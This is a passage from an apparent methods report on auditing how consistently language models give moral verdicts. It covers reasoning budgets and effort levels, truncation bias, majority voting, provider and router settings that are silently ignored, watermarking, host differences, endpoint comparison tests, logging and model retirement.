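| Friend's feelings | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.594 |
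| Wasted years | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| All traces | 1.00 | | 0.602 |

The model recommends praise about 60% of the time, but an auditor who reads the token probabilities after one trace will see either 99% or 2%. Sampling the verdict 100 times after the same trace has the same problem, since about 99 of the 100 verdicts will match. The auditor needs a fresh trace for every sample. Averaging the token probabilities over 100 fresh traces is also valid, but its standard error is 4.8 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for counting the verdicts, because nearly all the variation is between traces.

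*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks p_k, the distribution of final answers given the first k steps of a trace, averaged over all the ways the trace could continue. An audit aims to measure p_0, the distribution before the first step. The token probabilities at the end of a finished trace are the last distribution in the series and can be very different from p_0.

Writing an explanation first narrows the final distribution. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B judge the quality of texts with and without a short explanation before the score. The spread of the score was smaller after an explanation in all 12 comparisons. When GPT-4o chose the better of two texts on one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.065 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the researchers used greedy decoding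 for the explanation, so they measured the spread after only one explanation per judgment. Another explanation might have led to the opposite score with equal certainty.

Fresh traces can uncover that kind of split, which a single trace hides because it ends in one answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a job applicant, running each prompt 100 times. On eight prompts chosen for their mixed answers, the model said yes 46% of the time on average.

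### Ways to control reasoning

| Control | What the auditor sets | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | The verdict comes first | Whether "off" means none or merely very little |
| Prompted explanation | An instruction to explain before deciding | How much the model writes |
| Token budget | The maximum length of the trace | How much of the budget the model uses |
| Named effort level | A label such as "low" or "high" | What the label does inside the service |
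| Adaptive reasoning | Nothing, or a general level | How much the model reasons about each dilemma |

Any model can be prompted for an explanation, but the other forms of reasoning depend on how the developer trained it. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) analyzes trained deliberation and prompted explanation separately in trolley problems, because the two may follow different patterns.

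Asking for an explanation also changes the prompt, and the explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the explanation ahead of the verdict, the share of verdicts that put all the blame on one side fell from 71.0% to 67.2%.

A token budget gives the cleanest comparison because the auditor can keep everything else fixed. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), which tests how models interpret "some" and "or", caps the reasoning trace while keeping the model's weights, prompt template and sampling settings the same. It treats changes to on/off switches and named effort levels as comparisons between modes, since these can also alter the template or the hidden instructions.

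### Why "high" differs between models

Each provider decides what its reasoning-effort labels mean. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, five models judged 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on at settings meant to be light. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer, GPT-5.5 used 84, Gemini 3 Flash 532, DeepSeek V3.1 912 and Qwen3.5 2,639. The labels also differed, since GPT-5.5 ran at "medium" and Gemini at "low".

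Even within one model, an effort label can be a poor guide to how much reasoning takes place. Huang found that at low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of calls, and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote none on 99.1%. Comparing "no reasoning" with "low effort" on these models would therefore mostly compare two sets of answers produced without reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven reasoning tokens when given a budget of about 8,000, and a median of 656 at maximum effort.

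*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports something similar for reasoning puzzles. On arithmetic, the two models tested wrote traces of almost the same length at every effort level. In the paper's interpretation, the setting is an upper limit, and training largely determines how much of it a model uses on each problem.

An audit should report the tokens used as well as the setting requested. The median alone is not enough, because a model might skip reasoning on most dilemmas and write thousands of tokens on a few. It also helps to give the share of answers with no reasoning, the share that hit the limit and, with adaptive reasoning, the token counts for each dilemma. Token counts aren't perfectly comparable across models, which divide text differently, but they are much better than setting labels.

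### How an output limit removes hard cases

Many services stop a model after a set number of tokens, and the limit often covers both the reasoning trace and the answer. If the trace uses up the limit, there is no verdict. Dropping these runs from the data can bias the results, because long traces are not a random sample.

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked people and models to estimate how likely various conclusions were. Gemini 3 wrote longer traces on items where people's estimates varied more, with a correlation of 0.50. These were not moral questions, but models plausibly write longer traces on contested dilemmas for the same reason.

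Suppose an audit has 150 clear dilemmas and 50 contested ones. Two answers to the same dilemma agree 98% of the time on the clear ones and 55% of the time on the contested ones, so average agreement is 87%. The reasoning limit cuts off 2% of traces on clear dilemmas and 60% on contested ones, and the auditor keeps a pair of answers only if both traces finished. About 96% of the clear pairs survive but only 16% of the contested pairs, which raises measured agreement to 96% even though the model has not changed.

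The limit can also distort the verdicts on a single dilemma if one side takes longer to argue. If a model recommends praise in 62% of its answers, and the limit removes 10% of the traces that lead to praise and 50% of those that lead to honesty, praise makes up 75% of the remaining answers.

Models differ greatly in how often they reach the token limit before they finish reasoning. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asked two open models to think about what was at stake before acting, within 512 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B finished its reasoning in 90% of runs and OLMo-3 in 8%. The study rightly reports the two results separately and does not compare their magnitudes.

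Time limits have the same effect. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a study of decisions under deadlines, 99.8% of answers arrived within 10 seconds at low effort, compared with 91.1% at high effort. An audit with a 10-second timeout would lose about 9% of the high-effort answers and almost none of the low-effort ones.

An auditor can close an unfinished trace and make the model answer instead of dropping the trace. This keeps the dilemma in the data but may change the verdict. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, tried this on eight scenes in which a person or animal at little risk competes for attention with an object that is about to be damaged. Qwen3.5-27B attended to the person or animal first in 66% of answers when it finished reasoning, but in only 28% to 38% when the researchers cut the same traces to 64, 128 or 256 tokens. They had chosen scenes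 where models favoured the person or animal unusually often, so the size of the drop may differ for other dilemmas.

The safest course is to rerun unfinished answers with a higher limit. If that isn't possible, the auditor can report them as a separate category and give a range for each verdict's total. For example, if 56 of 100 answers favor praise, 34 favor honesty and 10 are unfinished, praise would have received between 56 and 66 verdicts had every answer finished.

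### Reasoning models on the Reddit posts

Reasoning might make verdicts less dependent on how the question is posed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with four reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. They presented each of 1,200 Reddit posts, 100 original and 1,100 altered, under three protocols that arranged the instructions and answer format differently.

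The overall flip rate was 19.4%, ranging from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe this as similar to the 22% to 28% they found when they rearranged the instructions for ordinary models. The comparison is rough because the range for ordinary models comes from the 100 original posts alone. Even with reasoning, the verdicts clearly depended on the protocol.

The researchers then looked for verification in the traces, places where the model checks its conclusion against the facts or reconsiders its first leaning. Three of the models expose their traces, and another model labelled 9,831 of a possible 10,800. Verification appeared in 45.8% of the labelled traces. Verdicts agreed across the three protocols 37.9% of the time when verification appeared under all of them, and 76.2% of the time when it appeared under none.

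When models that check their reasoning give less consistent verdicts, the dilemmas are a likelier cause than the checking. When one model verified its reasoning on a scenario, the others did so 85.2% of the time, which suggests that some scenarios lead any model to check. Those scenarios are probably the ambiguous ones, where verdicts are unstable with or without checking.

A difference like this could arise even if checking helped. Suppose that without checking, verdicts would agree on 80% of clear dilemmas and 30% of contested ones, and that checking raises agreement by five percentage points. If the model checks only the contested dilemmas, agreement is 35% on the dilemmas it checks and 80% on the rest.

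The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning budget either, because no model ran at several budgets and most of the reasoning models are different systems from the ordinary models in the main study. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, for example, differ in training as well as in how much they write. The same problem affects *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), which found that OpenAI's reasoning models answered a trolley problem decisively under every wording, while GPT-4o was split or refused under one of them. That result describes those models fairly, but it doesn't show how reasoning would have affected GPT-4o's answers.

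### Varying effort within one model

A better comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only its reasoning setting. Few studies do this with moral questions, and most focus more on which verdict the model favours than on whether it reaches the same verdict on repeated runs.

The study by Li and colleagues is the most useful for consistency. In one of its prompts, a healthy girl is playing in ankle-deep seawater and a camera is lying in the same water. A robot must choose which to deal with first, and the other must wait 30 seconds. The researchers wrote 285 prompts from 34 basic scenes and ran each one four times at every setting. They don't treat either choice as morally correct, though all four human raters chose the object every time.

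| Model | Settings | Person or animal first | Prompts with no conflict in four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None, max | 31%, 3% | 92%, 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off, max | 14%, 7% | 65%, 90% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Low, max | 18%, 6% | 62%, 82% |
| Kimi K3 | Low, max | 17%, 5% | 65%, 85% |
| MiniMax M3 | Disabled, adaptive | 44%, 5% | 25%, 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Reduced, default | 7%, 8% | 88%, 85% |
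| Qwen3.5-27B | Off, on | 47%, 28% | 31%, 54% |
| dots3-note-prev | Off, on | 32%, 18% | 30%, 61% |

Six of the eight models became much more consistent with more reasoning. But they also chose the object over the person or animal more often, and a model that nearly always makes the same choice will have more matching answers. If MiniMax had the same 44% chance of choosing the person or animal on every prompt, its four answers would match on 14% of prompts. At 5%, they would match on 81%. The shift in preference could therefore account for most of MiniMax's rise in consistency from 25% to 84%.

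An audit needs to report the verdicts alongside their consistency, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. The model was 92% consistent both without reasoning and at maximum effort, but it consistently put the person or animal first on 27% of the prompts without reasoning and on none at maximum effort. An audit that reported only consistency would have found no difference between these two settings. Consistency also didn't rise steadily with effort. It was 87% at low effort, then 90%, 93% and 89% at the next three levels.

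In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, each model gave three answers per scenario with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting, and three with it on. The majority verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Some of these changes are noise. A model's three answers in the same mode disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so resampling alone could change the majority on up to about 5. The effects for DeepSeek and Qwen are probably real but small. Claude did so little reasoning that its result is weak evidence of how reasoning affects verdicts.

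The same paper concludes that reasoning substantially reduces inconsistency when a scenario's details change, such as a person's race or religion. The conclusion rests on ten groups of three scenarios. With reasoning, the number of inconsistent groups fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and stayed at one for the other two models. The direction is encouraging, but a drop of at most two groups per model is too small to call substantial.

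Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, varied reasoning effort on questions about whether someone broke a rule, such as whether a visitor in brand-new shoes violates an apartment's shoe ban that is meant to keep the floor clean. Five models answered at low, medium and high effort, with 60 runs of eight scenarios at each level. Effort made no detectable difference for three of them. GPT-OSS 120B found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to the literal text of the rule as effort rose. The researchers discarded 10 of GPT-OSS's high-effort runs for invalid or ambiguous answers, compared with 5 at each of the other levels. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, but uneven losses like this can bias a comparison.

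Huang measured how far a model's verdict depends on the form of a yes/no question. On a scale from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (the maximum), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.91 without reasoning, and reasoning cut this by 0.70. More reasoning effort didn't always reduce the dependence. As effort increased, GPT-5.4-mini's score rose from 0.01 to 0.19 and then fell to 0.11. GPT-5.6-Luna's score stayed close to 0.08, but a separate bias towards whichever verdict counts as affirmative fell from 0.42 to 0.22.

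Together, these studies suggest that reasoning often makes verdicts steadier, though how much depends heavily on the model and the question. They don't establish how much reasoning is needed. None of them combines controlled token budgets, contested dilemmas, rewordings and enough repeats to separate the effect of wording from noise.

### An experiment that would isolate the budget

An auditor could run the missing experiment on one open model. A reasonable version would use 200 dilemmas, half of them contested, in two wordings each. The model would answer each wording ten times at each of five reasoning budgets (0, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, and no cap), for a total of 20,000 answers. Every dilemma would appear at every budget, so the budget would not depend on a dilemma's difficulty, as reasoning length does when the model controls it.

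The weights, prompt template and temperature would stay the same. When a reasoning trace reached its token cap, the software would close it and ask for the verdict, and the auditor would count how often this happened. Plotting the results against the tokens actually used would show whether the budgets had differed in practice.

A control condition would help separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of simply writing more. *Principled Under Pressure* has a good one, in which the model restates the situation in detail without evaluating it, under the same token budget. In that study, moral deliberation moved the models' actions closer to their own stated judgments than the restatement did.

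The analysis should report how often each verdict occurs, how often repeats agree, and how much the verdicts change between wordings. These measures can change in different directions. For example, reasoning, like greedy decoding, could make every repeat agree while exaggerating the effect of a rewording.

With a closed model, the auditor may be able to set only a named effort level, not a token budget. The same design is still worth running, but it compares modes of the service, so the auditor can't attribute the result to the number of tokens.

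### Majority voting as a separate system

Some developers have a model write several reasoning traces and return the most common answer, which can improve accuracy on problems with right answers. In a consistency audit, this creates a system that is more consistent than the model alone. The table assumes a model that recommends praise in 62% of single answers.

| Traces per vote | Votes for praise | Two votes agree |
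|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 53% |
| 5 | 72% | 59% |
| 25 | 89% | 81% |
| 101 | 99% | 99% |

Voting resembles lowering the temperature, but acts on whole verdicts instead of tokens. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) makes the connection precise. It sums each answer's probability over the reasoning traces that lead to it, raises that sum to a power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. As the power grows, the probability of the answer with the largest sum approaches 1.

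Greedy decoding can give a different answer from a vote over many sampled responses. In the earlier example, greedy decoding always recommends telling the truth because "Honesty" is the most likely first word, but a large vote would almost always recommend praise.

The size of the majority also measures consistency, and Samanta and colleagues use it that way, but it overstates consistency when the vote has only a few traces. With five traces from the 62–38 model, the winning side gets 71% of the votes on average, partly because the less likely verdict sometimes wins.

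If a product uses voting, its audit should too. Each sample is then one complete vote, so ten samples of a five-trace vote require 50 traces. If users receive single answers, the audit should measure single answers. Publishing the verdict of every trace allows both measurements, since readers can work out the result of a vote from the individual verdicts but not the reverse.

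## Settings and model versions that the provider controls

An auditor can fix the temperature or the reasoning budget only if the provider allows it, and providers of many of the newest commercial models don't. The provider can also change the software around a model or withdraw the model. An auditor of a closed model therefore has to find out which settings took effect and whether the same model answered throughout the audit.

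### What auditors can still set

From Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) onwards, Claude models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic's *API versions* says that in the API version dated 21 October 2026, a request that includes any of these settings fails on every model, including older ones.

An auditor who wants to vary Claude's temperature now needs an older model, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an older version of the interface. The programming libraries Anthropic released on 21 October use the new version by default, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, so a routine update can break a working audit script. But the script stops with an error, so nobody records a temperature that had no effect.

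Anthropic has also restricted control over reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and it rejects requests that switch reasoning off or set a token budget. Auditors can choose only a named effort level, so they couldn't run the earlier token-budget experiment on this model.

If an audit doesn't set the effort level, models may run at different levels because their defaults differ. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, whereas its predecessor, Opus 5, defaulted to high. Claude Fable 5.2 also defaults to high, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Setting the same level for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 only partly makes them comparable, because Opus 5.5 tends to reason more at any given level. Asking for a direct answer doesn't reliably prevent reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, such an instruction didn't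 stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning when effort was set to medium or above.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is more flexible because the auditor can turn off the reasoning that comes before an answer when effort is set to high or below. Anthropic's interface also lists the reasoning modes each model accepts, and an auditor can save that list as evidence of which modes were available that day.

OpenAI lists seven effort levels, from "none" to "max", but not every reasoning model supports all of them. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* warns that support for other parameters also varies, particularly on newer reasoning models. *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, has a user-compiled table covering models up to GPT-5.2. In that table, reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its effort is "none". The same exception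 may not apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, but an auditor can check with a single direct request.

In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that OpenAI has also marked its seed setting as deprecated in the older Chat Completions interface and that the newer Responses interface has no such setting. The older interface could also return a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration of the servers behind the model. According to OpenAI's description, which a user quotes in *Seed param and reproducible output do not work*, developers can use the code with a seed to spot server changes that might affect repeatability. Fingerprints are worth logging when responses include them because a new code is evidence of a change, though answers can still differ when the code stays the same.

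Google left the temperature adjustable in Gemini 3, which it released in November 2025, but advised developers to keep it at 1, warning that lower values could make the model loop or perform worse. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* ran Gemini 3 Flash at temperature 0, so it measured that model's repeat stability at a setting Google advises against.

| Model | Temperature and top-p | Reasoning |
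|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not available | Always on, default effort high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not available | Always on, default effort medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not available | Can be off before the answer, at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Available with older API versions | Token budget or effort level |
| GPT-5.2 | Available with effort "none" | "None", then "low" to "xhigh" |

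The providers give few reasons for these limits. Anthropic says it deprecates parameters that "no longer apply to current models" and recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Prompting is a poor substitute in an audit, because asking for steadier or more varied answers changes the question. Google's warning about looping is more informative, since auditors can check for looping at low temperatures.

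### Routers that drop settings

Many auditors reach models through a router, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models in a common format. Routers make it easy to run the same script on dozens of models, but they can also hide that a model doesn't support a setting.

OpenRouter, a popular service for sending requests to many models, silently ignores temperature, top-p and top-k on Claude Opus 4.7. A request with temperature zero succeeds, but the model answers at its default temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same behaviour for Claude Sonnet 5. An auditor who relies on the script would report a temperature of zero for answers generated at the default. According to the documentation for LiteLLM, a similar tool, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for a non-default temperature, which is less convenient but much safer for an audit.

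OpenRouter also ignored its main reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when it began passing the setting on to Anthropic. An auditor who tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low, medium and high effort in May, using only that setting, would have run all three tests at the same effort and could have concluded that effort does not affect moral verdicts. The same script in July would have tested three different levels, and the auditor could have mistaken any change in verdicts since May for drift in the model.

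The default for an omitted setting can depend on how a request reaches the model. According to OpenRouter's guide, Claude Sonnet 5 uses adaptive reasoning at high effort by default for direct requests, but OpenRouter users have to switch reasoning on. If two teams leave reasoning unset and send the same dilemma to the model, one directly and the other through OpenRouter, they could end up comparing answers written with reasoning to answers written without it.

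The auditor's own code can cause similar problems. One contributor to the forum thread on GPT-5 settings shared a function that replaces an unsupported effort level with the nearest supported one. GPT-5 Pro accepts only high effort, so the function would turn a request for low effort into one for high. The substitution keeps an application running, but an audit should stop and report the mismatch.

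To test whether a temperature setting works, an auditor can ask for a one-sentence story 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 1. If the setting works, most of the stories at 0 should be the same and most of those at 1 should differ. If both sets are equally varied, something between the script and the model is probably dropping the setting. To test a reasoning effort setting, the auditor can compare the number of reasoning tokens used at the lowest and highest levels, preferably on hard questions, because some models barely reason about easy ones at any level.

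### A study that ran into these problems

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) documents the problem unusually well. The study gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. It posed each problem's four versions five times each and sent every request through OpenRouter at temperature zero.

The temperature setting didn't take effect on every model. On 17 June 2026, Akimitsu sent GPT-5.5 a request through OpenRouter with a temperature of 1.5 and received a normal answer, although OpenAI's own interface rejects the setting for that family of models. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts a temperature but ignores it. When Akimitsu sent DeepSeek R1 the same prompt twice at temperature zero, the answers had the same result but different text, and their reasoning differed in length by about 13%.

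Akimitsu therefore interprets consistency differently for the two groups of models. Where temperature zero works, an inconsistent model has failed to repeat its greedy answer. Where it doesn't, the model has varied under its default sampling. Akimitsu argues that both results are meaningful because the model has given different answers to the same question. That is fair for describing a single model, but it makes models difficult to compare.

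This difficulty affects one of the study's findings. The irrelevant passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent and models with no reasoning mode slightly more consistent. But some of the reasoning models were sampling at their default temperatures, while most of the models without reasoning ran at temperature zero. The analysis adjusts for each model's usual level of consistency, but not for the fact that greedy decoding hides small changes in probability that sampling reveals, so temperature could explain part of the difference. The study's main result, a 12-point fall in accuracy, is much less exposed to this problem because 37 of the 38 models became less accurate.

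Microsoft's documentation, which Akimitsu cites, also lists token probabilities as unavailable on OpenAI's reasoning models, so the shortcut that Costa and colleagues used to calculate temperature curves doesn't work on them.

### What a model name guarantees

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, and an alias is a name that the provider can point at a newer snapshot. The format of a name doesn't always show which it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot although it contains no date, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-5" was an alias for the latest dated version of that model. An older edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* says that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

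If a provider points an alias to a new model version during an audit, the results can change a great deal. Akimitsu cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, although the model's name in the interface hadn't changed.

A model's behaviour can change even when auditors use the same snapshot. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model ID, but it can change the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It says that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A minor difference in sampling could change the model's verdict on a contested dilemma.

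Safety classifiers can also cause a different model to answer. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Opus 5.5, the service returns a technically successful response marked as a refusal. Developers can have the service automatically retry blocked requests on another model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 can be Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. An audit should leave this option off and count the refusals. Otherwise, some verdicts will be attributed to the wrong model.

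### A watermark that may affect repeated answers

In 2026 Anthropic began adding a statistical watermark to Claude's text, including text from models it had already released. On 3 November it announced that the watermark covered Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the software normally uses a random number to settle a close choice between words. With the watermark, the software instead uses a secret key and the few preceding words.

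This could affect a consistency audit. If an auditor sends the same dilemma 100 times, the same words precede every answer. If the key and those words alone determined the first word of the answer, all 100 answers would start with the same word. A one-word verdict would then look perfectly consistent, much as it would if the auditor had reused one seed.

Anthropic doesn't discuss repeated requests in its explanation, and its software may include other randomness that prevents the problem. The evidence it cites is about quality. For example, Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary answers and found no significant difference. That comparison wouldn't detect a loss of variety between answers to the same prompt.

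An auditor can test whether apparent consistency comes from reusing the exact text of a prompt by adding an arbitrary case number to the end of each one. If 100 requests with the same number all return "praise", but only 62 of 100 requests with different numbers do, the repeated text explains the consistency. The auditor would need to try several numbers before concluding this, since any single one could happen to favour praise for another reason.

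On some older models, temperature may also affect the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably carry the watermark at non-default temperatures. A temperature sweep on that model could therefore switch the watermark off at every setting except the default.

### The same open weights on different hosts

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so several companies often host the same one. Their versions may still give different answers, partly because of quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at four bits. The coarser weights shift the token scores slightly. This shift affects every request, unlike the rounding differences that come from server load, so repeating a question on one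 host won't reveal it.

Hosts also set different limits on answer length. Akimitsu found that one host of DeepSeek R1 cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens and another at about 16,000. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests across hosts, so the same question could produce a complete answer on one attempt and a truncated one on the next.

Akimitsu dealt with this by excluding hosts with low limits for 12 of the models. The script also retried truncated answers up to twice, which left only 133 of the 45,600 planned answers truncated. These steps protected the accuracy scores well, but OpenRouter could still choose among the remaining hosts, so a model's five answers to one question may have come from different hosts. In a consistency audit, differences between hosts would look like inconsistency in the model.

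The alternative is to name one permitted host and forbid substitutes. Akimitsu tried a version of this but dropped it because OpenRouter couldn't match the host names and the requests failed. For an audit, a failed request is often better than an answer from an unknown host, so finding the right name is worth the trouble.

Hidden text can also differ. Consumer chatbots usually have a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message, so an audit of a bare model doesn't describe the chatbot built on it. Hosts of open models also wrap each message in a template, which may contain a default system prompt. These differences could have a large effect, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed more than a fifth of verdicts just by moving their instructions into the system message.

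The input token count that a service reports can reveal some of these additions. If one host reports 212 tokens for a prompt and another host with the same tokeniser reports 260 for the same prompt, the second has probably added something. Matching counts are weaker evidence that nothing was added, because a host could leave its own text out of the count.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

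An endpoint is an address where a service answers requests for a model. An auditor can check whether two endpoints behave alike by sending both the same prompts many times and comparing the answers. The auditor might compare a provider's endpoint with their own copy of an open model or, for a closed model, with answers saved from an earlier date.

A general method compares the similarity of answers within each endpoint with the similarity between endpoints:

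D = S_AA + S_BB − 2S_AB

S_AA is the average similarity of two answers from endpoint A, S_BB is the same for endpoint B, and S_AB is the average similarity of one answer from each. D, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is zero on average if the endpoints behave identically. For verdicts, similarity can be 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. If A recommends praise 62% of the time and B 57%, then S_AA is 0.529, S_BB is 0.510, S_AB is 0.517, and D is 0.005.

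To judge whether a value of D could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the endpoint labels among the answers to each dilemma and recalculates D, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the endpoints probably differ.

Detecting small differences takes many answers. The table gives the approximate number needed from each endpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a shift, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The figures are for contested dilemmas with verdict rates near 50%. The last two columns are for a test that combines 50 dilemmas, each shifting by the stated amount in either direction.

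| Shift in verdict rate | Answers, one dilemma | Answers per dilemma, 50 dilemmas | Total, 50 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 120 | 6,000 |
| 10 points | 390 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 20 points | 95 | 8 | 400 |

The combined test needs more answers in total, but it covers all 50 dilemmas and detects shifts that cancel out in the average. If the model moved towards honesty on half the dilemmas and towards kindness on the other half, its overall lean would stay the same even though many of its verdicts had changed.

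Comparing the full text of the answers can detect a difference between endpoints with far fewer requests than comparing verdicts, because a paragraph contains many word choices and a verdict only one. But the difference may be morally irrelevant. A sensitive text test would flag two endpoints that give the same advice if one writes "your friend" and the other writes "the friend". A text test therefore works well as a first check, which the auditor can follow with a comparison of verdicts.

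These tests don't identify the cause of a difference, which could be new weights, quantisation, a hidden prompt or a dropped temperature setting. Passing a test doesn't prove that two endpoints are the same either. With 30 answers to each of 50 contested dilemmas, the 95% margin around the difference in average lean is still about 3.6 points. A dishonest host could also recognise published test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

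An auditor who tests an unchanged endpoint for changes every week at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% for each test keeps that chance near 5%.

### Reference dilemmas during the audit

An audit may take days or weeks, and the service can change partway through. Auditors can look for such changes by repeating a fixed set of reference dilemmas throughout the audit.

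Contested dilemmas are the most sensitive references, because small changes in token scores affect their verdicts most. A few clear cases are still useful because they can reveal cruder faults, such as a new safety filter that blocks every question about self-harm.

Mixing reference dilemmas in with the other requests works better than running them only at the start and end. Suppose every tenth request in a 20,000-request audit is a contested reference dilemma. Each half of the audit then yields about 1,000 reference answers, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 6 points in their average lean. With only 200 answers from each half, the shift would have to be about 14 points. Auditors can therefore use reference dilemmas to detect a replaced model or a large change in settings, but they will miss subtle drift unless the audit is big.

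Answer length, refusal rate and reasoning tokens are also worth tracking. For example, when OpenRouter began passing on the effort setting, an audit at low effort might have shown a sudden drop in reasoning tokens before it had collected enough verdicts to detect a change in them. If the references shift, the auditor can report results before and after that date separately, because pooling them would count the change in the service as inconsistency in the model.

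### Logs that show what happened

The script alone can't show what the model received, so an auditor needs the full request and the raw response, with the date and time, for every answer. Akimitsu's log is a good example of much of this. It records token counts, response time, the reason the model stopped, the cost and the model that served the request. An audit should also record the versions of the API and the client library and, for open models, the host.

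If the audit uses a router, auditors can check the log by also sending a small share of the dilemmas directly to the provider. If a setting causes an error in the direct request but not through the router, it never took effect in the routed requests.

Audits should state which settings the auditor couldn't control. For Claude Opus 5.5, the temperature entry should be "not available, provider default". Entering "0" because the script set it to zero would be false, and a blank field would suggest that the auditor forgot it. A setting that the service accepted without any visible effect should have its own label, such as "sent, effect unconfirmed".

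### Retirement

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. It says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to check an audit of a retired model now.

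Several of the studies discussed above already depend on retired models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its own platforms on 19 February 2026, before van Nuenen and Sachdeva's paper came out in March. It withdrew Claude Sonnet 4, which Libert and colleagues tested, on 15 June, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most robust model in the main results of Costa and colleagues, on 30 November. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude services they run, so a model may remain available there longer, though possibly on a different serving system.

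The best time to compare an old model with its successor is when the successor is released, because auditors who wait for a retirement notice may have only two months to run the comparison. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026 and retired Sonnet 4.5 nine weeks later.

Comparing a new model directly with an old one can mislead if the new model no longer supports a setting that the original audit used. For example, if the audit ran the old model at temperature zero and the new model accepts only its default temperature, the auditor can run the old model at both temperatures while it is still available.

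| Run | Repeated answers agree |
|---|---|
| Old model at zero | 97% |
| Old model at its default | 85% |
| New model at its default | 90% |

Without the middle run, the new model would look 7 points less consistent than the old one. With it, the auditor can see that the temperature change accounts for a 12-point drop and that the new model is 5 points more consistent when both use their default temperatures. The defaults may still not be equivalent, but they are what users of each model get. The auditor can do the same for reasoning by running the old model at the effort level closest to the new model's.

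### An open model as a control

Providers can change or remove their snapshots of closed models, so including an open-weight model gives other teams something they can rerun later. The auditor should save a copy of the exact weights, which no one else can alter or delete, and record the serving software, precision and hardware.

Results from the open model test the audit itself, including the prompts, the code and the rules for sorting answers into verdicts. They can't confirm a finding about a closed model, because the two models may have quite different moral leanings. If a second team gets matching results on the open model but different results on the closed one, the closed service is the most likely source of the difference. If the open model's results don't match either, the problem is probably in the audit itself, and the second team can look for it without having to consider changes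 made by the provider.

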